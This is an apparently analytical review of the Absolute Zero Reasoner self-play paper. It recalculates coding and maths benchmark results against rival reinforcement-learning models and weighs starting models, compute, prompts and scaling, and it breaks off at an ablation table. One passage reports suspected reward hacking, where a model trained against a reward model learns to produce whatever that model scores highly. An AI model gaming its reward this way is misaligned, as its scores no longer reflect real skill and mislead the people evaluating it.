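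If ORZ's maths average were 43.0, as in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test, its overall average would rise to 49.3 and AZR-Coder-7B's lead would shrink to about 1.1 points. However, they tuned the settings for each model they tested, and AZR-Coder-7B might also have scored higher with tuned settings.

Four rivals beat AZR-Base-7B overall, but only one of them, ORZ, was strictly a zero-setting model. The other three, the two CodeR1 models and one AceCoder version, started from instruct models, which had already learned from worked solutions. Zhao and colleagues still group them under "zero-style".

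The overall average also favours models that do well in both coding and maths. ORZ's training set had no programming problems and CodeR1's had no maths, but both models were scored on both subjects. AZR-Coder-7B had the highest average because it was about level with the best models in coding and respectable in maths. That is a real achievement for one model, but against models trained on human-written problems in the subject being tested, AZR won by only 0.3 points in coding and lost in maths.

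A fairer comparison for the overall average would be with a model trained on good human-written problems in both subjects. Of the models compared, only PRIME-Zero was trained on both, and it had the lowest coding score, 37.2, despite its 27,000 programming problems. The quality of those problems may be part of the reason. Liu and Zhang tested a related model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which scored 39.9 on the same three kinds of test. They suggested that CodeR1 did better with less data because they had checked their problems, while PRIME's makers had used unfiltered ones. But Cui and colleagues report cleaning and filtering their data. Either way, the comparison includes no strong model trained on human-written problems in both subjects, so AZR's overall lead can't show how it would compare with one.

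### Against Alibaba's instruct models

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and AZR-Base-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B. Alibaba trained the instruct model with about 1 million worked examples and 150,000 feedback pairs for reinforcement learning. The instruct model scored 46.7 overall, and AZR-Base-7B scored 46.8. The instruct model was 1.1 points better in coding but 1.4 points worse in maths.

This is a tie. AZR-Base-7B got four AIME 2025 questions right and the instruct model got two, which alone moves the overall average by nearly 0.6 points. A tie is still impressive, because the instruct model had more than a million training examples and AZR had none. But Alibaba wanted a general assistant, and much of an instruct model's training goes into following requests and holding a conversation, which none of the nine tests measures. The result therefore shows that AZR's puzzles raised coding and maths scores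 as much as Alibaba's examples did, but not that the puzzles could replace those examples.

Zhao and colleagues don't compare AZR-Coder-7B with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruct version of the same starting model, but other teams have tested the instruct model on coding. Liu and Zhang measured an average of 61.0, just under AZR-Coder-7B's 61.6. Zeng and colleagues measured 86.0 on HumanEval+ and 71.4 on MBPP+, where AZR-Coder-7B has 83.5 and 69.6. The two teams' HumanEval+ scores for the instruct model differ by 3.7 points, or six questions, so these results can't show which model is better. They do suggest that Alibaba's ordinary instruct model was already about as good at coding as the AZR model that took first place.

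## Does AZR still win when the starting model is the same?

AZR-Coder-7B beat ORZ by 1.8 points, but it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, while ORZ started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B. AZR easily beat the other models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. When AZR started from Qwen2.5-7B, it roughly tied with one rival and lost to the other.

### How the starting model affects the ranking

A trained model's score has two parts:

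final score = starting model's score + gain from training

A ranking by final score credits the training method with the starting model's ability as well as the gains from training. For AceCoder, for example, Zeng and colleagues used the same questions and the same reward model to train two starting models. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the version trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 47.9 overall, and the version trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder scored 42.4. That 5.5-point gap is three times AZR's lead over ORZ, and little of it comes from the training method or the data.

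Subtracting the starting score doesn't fully correct for different starting models, because the starting model also affects how much a method can add. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder had almost the same overall score before training (39.8 and 40.2), but AZR added 7.0 points to the first and 10.2 to the second. A fair comparison therefore needs methods that began from the same model.

Four of the ten rivals qualify. The gains in brackets are calculated from the published averages.

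| Model | Code average | Maths average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B before training** | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| ORZ | 55.6 (+3.6) | 41.6 (+14.1) | 48.6 (+8.8) |
| AZR-Base-7B | 55.2 (+3.2) | 38.4 (+10.9) | 46.8 (+7.0) |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 54.0 (+2.0) | 38.5 (+11.0) | 46.3 (+6.5) |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before training** | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AZR-Coder-7B | 61.6 (+5.0) | 39.1 (+15.2) | 50.4 (+10.2) |
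| AceCoder-Rule (coder) | 60.0 (+3.4) | 28.5 (+4.6) | 44.3 (+4.1) |
| AceCoder-RM (coder) | 57.3 (+0.7) | 27.5 (+3.6) | 42.4 (+2.2) |

Zhao and colleagues also ran a matched comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, in which AZR finished 1.3 points behind a SimpleRL model.

Cui and colleagues trained PRIME-Zero from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the AZR paper's results table wrongly lists it under the coder model. No AZR model starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so PRIME-Zero doesn't provide a fifth comparison with the same starting model.

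The mistake changes how much PRIME-Zero's training seems to have affected its scores. If it had started from the coder model, training would have lowered its coding score by 19.4 points and raised its maths score by 21.9. From the maths model, the changes are −7.8 and +16.3. Cui and colleagues also tried their method on the plain Qwen2.5-7B, in a side experiment on reward models of different sizes. The best of those runs averaged 32.6 on the same six maths tests, far below the 45.8 that Zhao and colleagues measured for PRIME-Zero. The side experiments were shorter and the test conditions differed, so the 32.6 can't be ranked against AZR-Base-7B's 38.4. But PRIME-Zero's starting model is probably a large part of why it ranks first in maths.

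### Starting from Qwen2.5-7B

AZR-Base-7B's 0.5-point lead over SimpleRL-Zoo is too small to mean anything. The maths result is more interesting because AZR-Base-7B scored 38.4 to SimpleRL-Zoo's 38.5 without training on any of the 8,500 maths problems that SimpleRL-Zoo used, or on any others.

That tie depends partly on AIME 2025, a small test on which AZR-Base-7B got four questions right and SimpleRL-Zoo got one. The three extra correct answers add 1.7 points to AZR-Base-7B's maths average. On the other five tests, SimpleRL-Zoo averages 45.6 and AZR-Base-7B 43.4. AZR-Base-7B practised only on code puzzles, so coming within about two points of a maths-trained model is still a good result.

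ORZ beat AZR-Base-7B by 1.8 points, the same margin by which AZR-Coder-7B beat ORZ. ORZ and AZR-Base-7B scored nearly the same in coding, so almost all of the difference between them comes from maths. The published averages imply that ORZ scored about 7 points higher on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, taken together. Those tests have 1,175 questions in total, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck.

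### Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder

AZR-Coder-7B beat the better AceCoder model by 6.1 points overall, by far AZR's clearest win. It led by 1.6 points in coding and 10.6 in maths. Because each subject counts for half of the overall score, maths accounts for 5.3 of the 6.1 points.

The coding lead amounts to 26 more correct answers out of 1,422. AZR-Coder-7B solved 5 more HumanEval+ questions and 24 more LiveCodeBench problems, but 3 fewer MBPP+ tasks. The maths lead is much firmer. AZR-Coder-7B did better on all six tests, and it led the three large ones by 9.8 points on MATH500, 8.8 on Minerva and 10.8 on OlympiadBench.

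Neither AZR nor AceCoder trained on maths, so this comparison is between two kinds of training on code. AZR's kind helped far more with maths, but this lead doesn't show that its puzzles are better for maths than maths problems are.

Zeng and colleagues found that their other AceCoder model, trained with a reward model, did worse than the version rewarded for passing tests, so it is a weaker baseline. They suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even if the programs are no better.

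Of the models compared with AZR from the same starting model, only ORZ and SimpleRL-Zoo were trained mainly on human-written problems, since an AI model wrote AceCoder's questions. AZR scored lower than one of them and about the same as the other. These results therefore don't support the idea that AZR's puzzles are better training material than problems written by people.

### Does practice on code improve maths?

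Zhao and colleagues also conclude that AZR produces much stronger general reasoning, based on transfer, meaning improvement in a subject that a model didn't practise. AZR's two main models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in maths, while the six rival models trained on coding gained an average of 0.65.

The average for the rivals combines two very different groups, as a recalculation from the published scores shows.

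| Model | Maths average before | Maths average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCoder-RM (instruct) | 37.0 | 37.4 | +0.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule (instruct) | 37.0 | 36.9 | −0.1 |
| CodeR1-2k | 37.0 | 35.6 | −1.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | 37.0 | 33.5 | −3.5 |
| AceCoder-RM (coder) | 23.9 | 27.5 | +3.6 |
| AceCoder-Rule (coder) | 23.9 | 28.5 | +4.6 |

The mean change is 0.6 points, close to the paper's 0.65. The four models that started from instruct models lost an average of 1.2 points, and the two that started from the coder model gained an average of 4.1.

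The instruct models had less room to improve. Alibaba's training had already brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 37.0 in maths, and AZR's two main models finished at 38.4 and 39.1, so four of the six rivals started close to AZR's final scores. Higher scores were possible, since ORZ reached 41.6, but the instruct models had probably already made the easiest gains. The paper doesn't include an AZR run from an instruct model, which would show whether the puzzles add anything at that level.

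The two CodeR1 figures are also approximate, because Zhao and colleagues didn't list results for CodeR1's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. The table above uses the ordinary instruct model's 37.0 instead, as the paper's own average seems to do. Liu and Zhang tested the correct starting model only on coding, so CodeR1's true change in maths is unknown. In their coding tests, the starting model averaged 57.1 and the two CodeR1 models trained from it averaged 61.2 and 62.5.

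The fair comparison is between models that started from the coder model. Of these, AZR gained 15.2 points in maths and AceCoder gained 4.1 on average. AZR still transfers better, but AceCoder's gain is about six times the 0.65 points that the paper compares with AZR's gain.

One plausible reason is that two of AZR's three task types require the model to work through a program in words and give a short final answer, much as a maths test does. In one of the paper's examples, a program keeps a running total of a list and looks for two totals that differ by a target number. The model has to find an input that makes the program return 1. It does this by trial and error, working out the totals for several lists and rejecting them before it reaches [2, −1, 1] with a target of 1. AceCoder's training rewards a finished program, which may exercise this kind of arithmetic reasoning less.

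Transfer also occurs from maths to coding, where Zhao and colleagues report an average gain of 2.0 points for the maths-trained models, against 3.2 and 5.0 for AZR. The 2.0 matches the average for ORZ, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero, so it evidently leaves out PRIME-Zero, which is reasonable because PRIME-Zero also trained on programming problems.

Among the models that began from Qwen2.5-7B, however, AZR has no clear advantage in coding. ORZ, which trained on no programming problems, gained 3.6 points, slightly more than AZR-Base-7B's 3.2. On LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the coding tests, SimpleRL-Zoo solved about 225 problems after training only on 8,500 competition maths problems. AZR-Base-7B, which trained on puzzles about code, solved 223. The starting model had solved 154.

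### Why gains are less reliable than final scores

These gains all depend on the starting model's score, which is hard to measure. A base model may be able to solve a problem but give the answer in a form the scoring program can't use.

Zeng and colleagues tested the same coder model as Zhao and colleagues and got very different results:

| HumanEval+ score | Zeng and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
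|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before training | 53.0 | 80.5 |
| AceCoder-Rule (coder) | 78.0 | 80.5 |

The two teams' scores differ by 27.5 points for the untrained model but by only 2.5 for the trained one. AceCoder's training added 25 points in Zeng and colleagues' tests and nothing in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Measured from Zeng and colleagues' lower starting score, AZR-Coder-7B's final score of 83.5 would be a gain of about 30 points instead of 3.

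Maths scores vary in the same way. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with greedy decoding and measured 71.8 on MATH500, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 64.2, and 29.8 on Minerva, compared with 15.4. Across the five maths tests that both teams used, Cheng, Li and colleagues' scores averaged 39.5 and Zhao and colleagues' averaged 32.0.

If Zhao and colleagues' tests also understated the maths ability of Qwen2.5-7B and its coder version, then AZR's gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points come partly from the test conditions. The gains of SimpleRL-Zoo, ORZ and the coder-based AceCoder models would be too large by the same amount, so the differences between matched models would stay the same. The contrast with competing models that started from instruct models would shrink, because an instruct model has already been trained to present answers and its starting score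 is less likely to be too low.

### Differences in training length and computing power

Models that share a starting point can still differ in how long they trained and how many answers they generated. The makers' published settings give these approximate totals:

| Model | Training steps | Answers per step | Answers in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCoder (coder) | 80 | 2,048 | 160,000 |
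| AZR | 500 | up to 1,920 | up to 960,000 |
| ORZ | at least 680 | 8,192 | at least 5.5 million |

The figure for AZR consists of 192 proposals, 192 solutions and up to 1,536 extra attempts, 8 for each proposed puzzle. AceCoder wrote 8 programs for each of 256 questions, and ORZ wrote 64 answers to each of 128 problems. Hu and colleagues describe a sudden improvement around step 680, apparently in the 7-billion-parameter model's run, so training lasted at least that long.

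On this count, AZR generated about six times as many answers as AceCoder, and ORZ generated about six times as many as AZR. In both cases the model that generated more answers won, so more computing power could explain part of AZR's lead over AceCoder and part of ORZ's lead over AZR-Base-7B. ORZ's training also included a second network of the same size to estimate how well each answer was going, which AZR's algorithm doesn't need.

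Without the extra attempts, the gap between AZR and AceCoder is much smaller: AZR learns from 192,000 proposals and solutions, compared with about 160,000 programs for AceCoder. Neither count measures computing power exactly, because answers differ in length. Zeng and colleagues report that each AceCoder model took 48 hours to train on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Zhao and colleagues used clusters of Nvidia A800 chips but don't give a running time in their training details.

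AceCoder's training may also have stopped too early. Zeng and colleagues believed longer training would bring much larger gains, and AceCoder saw fewer than a quarter as many problems as AZR.

Zhao and colleagues defend AZR's unusually high number of training steps by arguing that a model trained on a fixed set of problems can overfit, improving on those problems but not on new ones. They argue that a constant supply of new puzzles makes this less likely. If so, AZR's ability to keep training is part of its merit. PRIME-Zero offers some support, because Cui and colleagues found that it stopped improving after about 50 steps, though they suspect this was because its answers had become too alike. CodeR1, however, seems to have trained for more steps than AZR, which took 500. Liu and Zhang's labels for its two versions indicate 1,088 steps on 2,000 problems and 832 steps on 12,000.

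The AZR paper compares only the finished AZR and AceCoder models, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the puzzles from the effect of longer training. That would require training AceCoder for longer or stopping AZR earlier, then comparing the two after the same amount of training.

### Differences in prompts

The models' training prompts also differed. Hu and colleagues trained ORZ on a template that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, who reasons and then gives an answer between markers. ORZ earned a reward only if the text between those markers matched the correct answer. PRIME-Zero's model card, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero*, gives a similar template but adds one closing instruction for maths and another for code. Testing a model with prompts worded differently from its training prompts could lower its score for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Zhao and colleagues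 specify greedy decoding when they describe their test procedure, but not the prompt that each rival received.

A mismatch of this kind might explain why PRIME-Zero scored lower in coding than its starting model. By contrast, in Cui and colleagues' own tests of a related model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, reinforcement learning raised the score on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench from 17.8 to 28.6. That model had first learned from worked solutions, so the two cases aren't identical, but PRIME-Zero may be better at coding than its score in the AZR comparison suggests.

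## How do the gains depend on the starting model's size and family?

AZR-Base-7B and AZR-Coder-7B started from two models of the same size and family. Zhao and colleagues also ran AZR on four others: Alibaba's coder models with 3 and 14 billion parameters (3B and 14B), the general Qwen2.5-14B, which has had no extra training on code, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that "bigger bases yield bigger gains", and they add in the NeurIPS abstract that AZR works at different model scales and with "various model classes". The claim about size is well supported between 3B and 7B but not between 7B and 14B, and the claim about model classes depends on one Llama model.

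### Results for the Qwen models

The table shows each Qwen model's averages before and after AZR training, with the gains in brackets. Zhao and colleagues published only individual test scores for the general 14B model, so its averages are calculated from those scores.

| Starting model | Code average | Maths average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 (+3.7) | 18.8 → 26.5 (+7.7) | 35.0 → 40.7 (+5.7) |
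| Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 (+5.0) | 23.9 → 39.1 (+15.2) | 40.2 → 50.4 (+10.2) |
| Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 (+3.6) | 20.2 → 43.0 (+22.8) | 40.1 → 53.3 (+13.2) |
| General 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 (+3.2) | 27.5 → 38.4 (+10.9) | 39.8 → 46.8 (+7.0) |
| General 14B | 55.5 → 58.2 (+2.8) | 28.7 → 41.9 (+13.3) | 42.1 → 50.1 (+8.0) |

The AZR paper gives two sets of figures for the larger coder models' overall gains. The text gives 10.2 points for the 7B model and 13.2 for the 14B model, but a table gives 10.5 and 13.5. Subtracting the starting scores from the final ones produces the lower figures, so the higher ones are probably mistakes. The paper also gives the 3B model's starting code average as 51.2, although the three test scores average 51.0.

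The 14B coder model has the highest overall score in the paper, 53.3. Among the coder models, the final score rises by 9.7 points from 3B to 7B but by only 2.9 from 7B to 14B. The general 14B model scores 50.1, slightly below AZR-Coder-7B.

In maths, AZR needed a 14B model to match the score of 41.6 that ORZ achieved with a 7B model trained on human-written problems. Oat-Zero and PRIME-Zero, also 7B models, scored higher than both 14B AZR models.

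### Do larger models gain more?

The results for the 3B and 7B models are good evidence that larger models gain more. The 7B coder model improved more than the 3B model in both coding and maths, even though it started ahead in both and so had less room to improve. After training, it answered 268 more of the 1,547 maths questions correctly than before, while the 3B model answered 153 more.

From 7B to 14B, the evidence is much weaker, because the 14B coder model started lower in maths. Its maths gain was 7.6 points larger than the 7B model's, and that difference has two parts:

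extra gain = higher final score + lower starting score

7.6 = (43.0 − 39.1) + (23.9 − 20.2) = 3.9 + 3.7

About half of the 14B model's extra gain over the 7B model comes from its lower starting score in maths. If it had started at the 7B model's 23.9 and still finished at 43.0, its overall gain would have been 11.4 points instead of 13.2.

The 14B coder model's starting score is suspiciously low. Before training, it got 29 of Minerva's 272 questions right, while the 3B coder model got 50. It also got no AIME questions right, while the 3B model got two. It would be strange if the larger model in the same series knew less maths. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes the series as strong in mathematics and gives the careful mixing of code and mathematical data in its training as one likely reason. A more plausible explanation for the low score is that the untrained 14B model often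 gave its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't use. In that case, part of its 22.8-point gain came from learning to present answers properly.

The 14B coder model's higher final score depends heavily on a few questions. After training, it got seven more questions right than AZR-Coder-7B on the two AIME tests and AMC 2023 combined. Because those tests are small, the seven questions account for 3.5 points of its 3.9-point lead in maths. On the three large maths tests, the 14B model averages 50.0 and the 7B model 49.1.

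Among the general models, the 14B model gained 8.0 points overall and the 7B model gained 7.0. A lower starting score can't explain the 14B model's larger gain, because it started ahead in both coding and math. The difference fits Zhao and colleagues' prediction that larger models gain more, but three or four AIME questions would be enough to produce it, and each gain comes from a single training run.

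Zhao and colleagues also describe the larger models as "more capable" and suggest that gains grow with the starting model's ability. The overall scores don't show this among the four larger Qwen models. Those that started at 39.8, 40.1, 40.2 and 42.1 gained 7.0, 13.2, 10.2 and 8.0 points respectively.

Training on human-written problems shows a similar pattern across sizes. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained general Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on about 8,000 maths problems each. (AceCoder's first author is a different Zeng.) Its average covers five of the maths tests in the AZR comparison, excluding AIME 2025, plus GSM8K, a test of primary-school word problems.

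| General Qwen2.5 model | Maths average before | Maths average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | +8.8 |
| 1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | +17.6 |
| 7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | +14.9 |
| 14B | 43.2 | 56.8 | +13.6 |
| 32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | +16.0 |

The smallest model gained the least, but size made no consistent difference among the others. The comparison is imperfect because the 0.5B model trained on easier problems. AZR's results could follow the same pattern, with the method working poorly below some minimum size and benefiting little from size above it. AZR's gains could also increase steadily with size, but three coder models are too few to establish that. Zhao and colleagues tested nothing larger than 14B and leave the question of how AZR scales to future work.

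### Coding gains and losses

Almost all the growth in AZR's gains with model size comes from maths. In coding, the three coder models gained 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points, from smallest to largest, and the larger general model gained slightly less than the smaller one. Larger models start with higher coding scores and have fewer errors left to fix, but the gains don't rise steadily even after allowing for that. The coder models closed about 8%, 12% and 9% of the gap between their starting averages and a perfect score.

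The individual tests vary much more than the averages. The table shows the change in each score, in points.

| Test | Coder 3B | Coder 7B | Coder 14B | General 7B | General 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +4.2 | +3.0 | +3.7 | −1.9 | −7.3 |
| MBPP+ | +3.1 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v1-5 | +4.4 | +11.8 | +7.6 | +7.8 | +13.5 |

Every model improved on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, and the four larger ones improved more there than on the short tasks. The general 14B model made the largest gain, from 191 problems solved to 310. This fits AZR's training, which prompts the model for puzzles that need many steps of reasoning.

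The same model also had the largest loss. Its HumanEval+ score fell from 78.0 to 70.7, or from 128 correct answers to 116, and this drop alone took 1.2 points off its overall average. After training, it did worse on this test than the 3B coder model, which got 117 right. The general 7B model got three fewer questions right on the same test, while all three coder models improved.

The answer format may be one reason. HumanEval+ requires completing a half-written function, which is close to what a base model already does. AZR's induction puzzles instead require reasoning followed by a complete new function, always named f. A general model might keep answering this way on questions where it lowers the score, while the coder models might avoid this because they had much more training on ordinary code. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but they show that training on self-made puzzles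 can make a model worse at simple programming tasks.

### Why did the 3B model level off?

Zhao and colleagues tracked the coder models on in-distribution tests of predicting a program's inputs and outputs. The 7B and 14B models kept improving after 200 training steps, but the 3B model seemed to level off. This supports the idea that the smallest model had less to gain from the method, and it suggests that longer training wouldn't have closed the gap. But those tests are only a rough guide to general coding and maths performance.

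Every run used the same settings, including the learning rate, the batch size and the 500 training steps. This makes the runs easy to compare, but the settings may suit some sizes better than others. The 3B model also wrote its own puzzles, so it may have levelled off because its puzzles were poor, because it was a poor solver, or both. Giving the 3B model puzzles written by the 14B model would help separate these explanations.

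*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) offers another possible explanation. Chae and colleagues ran AZR's published code on the 3B and 7B coder models and measured policy entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. Entropy fell during training at both sizes, though at different rates. A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer each time it tries a puzzle, so it rarely finds a better one to learn from. Chae and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the 3B model to level off. They lacked the computing power to study larger models and warn that the patterns they found may not hold for them.

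### A 14B rival trained on human-written problems

Zhao and colleagues compare their 3B and 14B models only with the models they started from, explaining that there were no established baselines at those sizes. However, there was one for the general 14B model, because Zeng, Huang and colleagues had already trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 8,000 of the harder problems from MATH. Zhao and colleagues cite that same paper for the SimpleRL-Zoo models they use as baselines at 7B and on Llama.

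The two teams used five of the same maths tests. Both also tested Qwen2.5-14B before training, so comparing its scores shows how closely their measurements agree.

| Test | Before (Zhao and colleagues) | Before (Zeng, Huang and colleagues) | After AZR | After SimpleRL-Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 23.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 57.6 |
| MATH500 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 76.2 | 80.2 |
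| Minerva | 28.3 | 24.3 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.4 | 33.5 | 42.5 | 44.9 |
| Average | 33.7 | 33.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 |

The starting averages are almost the same, but SimpleRL-Zoo finished 3.0 points ahead of AZR. Nearly all of that lead comes from AIME 2024, where SimpleRL-Zoo got seven questions right and AZR got three. The seven were partly luck, since the model averaged 14.2%, or about four questions, when Zeng, Huang and colleagues ran it 32 times on the same test. Using that average reduces the lead to 1.1 points.

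A lead of that size could easily come from differences in testing. At 7B, the SimpleRL-Zoo model scored 2.4 points higher on these five tests in its makers' own evaluation than in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. The fairest conclusion is that AZR and SimpleRL-Zoo are about level in maths at 14B, as they were at 7B. Doubling the model's size didn't give training on self-made puzzles a visible advantage over training on a small set of human-written problems, although this comparison doesn't cover coding.

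### Coder models against general models

The coder model finished ahead of the general one at both 7B and 14B. The table shows its lead in points at each stage, negative where it was behind.

| Size and stage | Code average | Maths average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before AZR | +4.6 | −3.6 | +0.4 |
| 7B after AZR | +6.4 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| 14B before AZR | +4.5 | −8.4 | −2.0 |
| 14B after AZR | +5.3 | +1.1 | +3.2 |

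Most of the coder models' lead in coding existed before AZR training. In maths, however, both coder models started well behind and finished slightly ahead. Zhao and colleagues highlight this change at 7B and conclude that coding skill acts as a "catalyst" for broader reasoning. A model that writes better programs can set itself better puzzles and follow them more accurately, so it may learn more from each one.

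The explanation is plausible, but the coder models' lead in maths comes from the small tests. On MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench together, the general models scored higher at both sizes, with 50.4 against 49.1 at 7B and 53.0 against 50.0 at 14B. At 14B, the general model answered 812 questions correctly across all six maths tests, and the coder model answered 784. The coder model has the higher maths average only because it got four more questions right on AIME 2024.

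The coder models improved more than the general models, even on the large tests. At 7B, the coder model gained 18.0 points on these tests and the general model gained 11.3. But if badly presented answers made the coder models' starting scores too low, some of their gain reflects an ability they already had.

Any advantage coder models have over general models under AZR could come from their additional training on code, the extra mathematics or simply the longer training. The coder models are Qwen2.5 models with further pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). About 70% of this was code, and the rest was ordinary text and mathematics. The general models were pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, so the coder models had roughly 30% more.

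The coder version is still the better starting model if coding counts for half of the score, but these results give no good reason to prefer it for maths alone.

### Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model from outside the Qwen family that Zhao and colleagues trained. It started much weaker than the Qwen models, with an overall score of 16.0 compared with 39.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. AZR raised its score to 19.2, while the SimpleRL-Zoo version, trained on human-written maths problems, reached 20.5.

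| Test | Before training | After AZR | After SimpleRL-Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 31.7 (52) | 35.4 (58) | 38.4 (63) |
| MBPP+ | 53.7 (203) | 50.8 (192) | 55.3 (209) |
| LiveCodeBench v1-5 | 0.0 (0) | 8.5 (75) | 7.4 (65) |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 (0) | 3.3 (1) | 0.0 (0) |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 0.0 (0) |
| AMC 2023 | 2.5 (1) | 5.0 (2) | 7.5 (3) |
| MATH500 | 10.6 (53) | 13.2 (66) | 22.2 (111) |
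| Minerva | 5.5 (15) | 14.0 (38) | 8.8 (24) |
| OlympiadBench | 2.1 (14) | 5.0 (34) | 4.7 (32) |
| Code average | 28.5 | 31.6 | 33.7 |
| Maths average | 3.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Overall average | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

AZR's gain on Llama is 3.2 points, smaller than on any of the Qwen models, and some of it is doubtful. About a sixth of the gain in maths comes from a single correct answer on AIME 2024. Nearly half of the overall gain comes from LiveCodeBench, where Llama's score rose from zero. A model that can solve more than half of MBPP+ should solve at least a few of LiveCodeBench's easy problems, so the zero probably means the scoring program couldn't use Llama's answers. After AZR training, Llama solved 11 fewer MBPP+ questions than before.

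SimpleRL-Zoo trained only on maths, but its lead over AZR comes mostly from coding, where it was 2.1 points ahead, compared with 0.4 in maths. Its best maths result was on MATH500, which comes from one of the collections it trained on. AZR got more questions right on Minerva and slightly more on OlympiadBench. On Qwen2.5-7B, AZR was slightly ahead in coding and overall. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that either kind of training suits one family better.

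The two teams also treated Llama differently. Zeng, Huang and colleagues adapted their method to it by using their easiest set of problems, taken from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH, and a short prompt that asked the model only to think step by step. They did not reward or penalize format. When they tried a penalty of −1 for answers in the wrong format, Llama's responses grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed.

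AZR trained Llama with the same settings and prompt template as the Qwen models, including a penalty of −1 for formatting errors. Llama improved, although similar conditions made Zeng, Huang and colleagues' training fail. The two experiments required different formats, so they aren't equivalent, but the result counts in AZR's favour and suggests that a version adapted to weaker models might have gained more.

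Problem difficulty matters for a weak model too. Zeng, Huang and colleagues found that a 7B Mistral model did worse the harder its training problems were, because it rarely found a correct answer to learn from. AZR should help here because its proposer gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver never gets right.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Zhao and colleagues present one example as evidence that Llama keeps track of a program's state. The program checks whether a word begins with "code", and the input is "cookie". Llama makes up the value "codecandide" for one variable and wrongly concludes that the check succeeds, but still gives the correct answer, False. That answer earns the reward, so training would reinforce the muddled reasoning. Unsound reasoning is especially likely to be rewarded when a puzzle has only two possible answers. A solver that guesses will be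 right about half the time, which earns the proposer an average reward of about 0.5 for setting the puzzle.

Most of the six maths tests are also too hard to measure a model at Llama's level well. After AZR training, Llama scored 5% or less on four of them. GSM8K, which Zhao and colleagues didn't include, would have been more informative. In Zeng, Huang and colleagues' tests, SimpleRL-Zoo training raised Llama's GSM8K score from 39.7 to 79.2, but raised its average on the other five maths tests only from 4.8 to 10.6. Any similar improvement from AZR would therefore hardly appear in Zhao and colleagues' results.

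### What can one Llama model show?

The Llama run shows that the AZR loop can work outside the Qwen family. Llama generated enough valid puzzles to train on, and its average score rose in both subjects. The phrase "various model classes" somewhat overstates this compatibility, since the paper tested only two model families.

Llama could have gained less than the Qwen models because it started out weaker or because it belongs to a different family, and the run can't show which. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the weaker starting model, which is reasonable. Family could also matter because Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions well and often check their own work, which Zeng, Huang and colleagues attribute to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining.

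Weak starting models don't always gain less from reinforcement learning. In Zeng, Huang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-Math-7B started at 11.3, close to Llama's 10.6, and gained 17.9 points from training on human-written maths problems, while Llama gained 11.4. Mistral-Small-24B started at 27.6 and gained 22.0, more than any of the general Qwen models. AZR might behave differently, because it requires a weak model to write its own training problems as well as solve them.

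A better test would compare models from different families that start with similar ability. Qwen2.5-0.5B started at 12.1 on Zeng, Huang and colleagues' tests, about the same as Llama. If AZR helped it much more than Llama, the difference would probably be due to model family. Small gains for both would point to their low starting ability instead. Training a stronger model from another family, such as Mistral-Small-24B, would show whether high starting ability leads to large gains outside the Qwen family.

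The project's collection of trained models on Hugging Face, andrewzh's *Absolute Zero Reasoner* (2025), contains the five Qwen models but no Llama model, so other researchers would have to repeat the Llama training to examine its results more closely.

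## How much of the gain comes from the model setting its own problems?

In AZR, the model practises on three kinds of puzzle about programs and writes the puzzles itself. The practice could account for most of the gains, and it doesn't require the model to write the puzzles, because anyone can make the same kinds from programs that people have already written. Zhao and colleagues tested several parts of their method by removing them, but they didn't run the experiment that would separate the effect of the practice from the effect of the model writing its own puzzles.

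### Removing parts of the method

Zhao and colleagues trained four reduced versions of AZR-Base-7B. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Version | Code average | Maths average | Overall average | Overall gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 | +7.0 |
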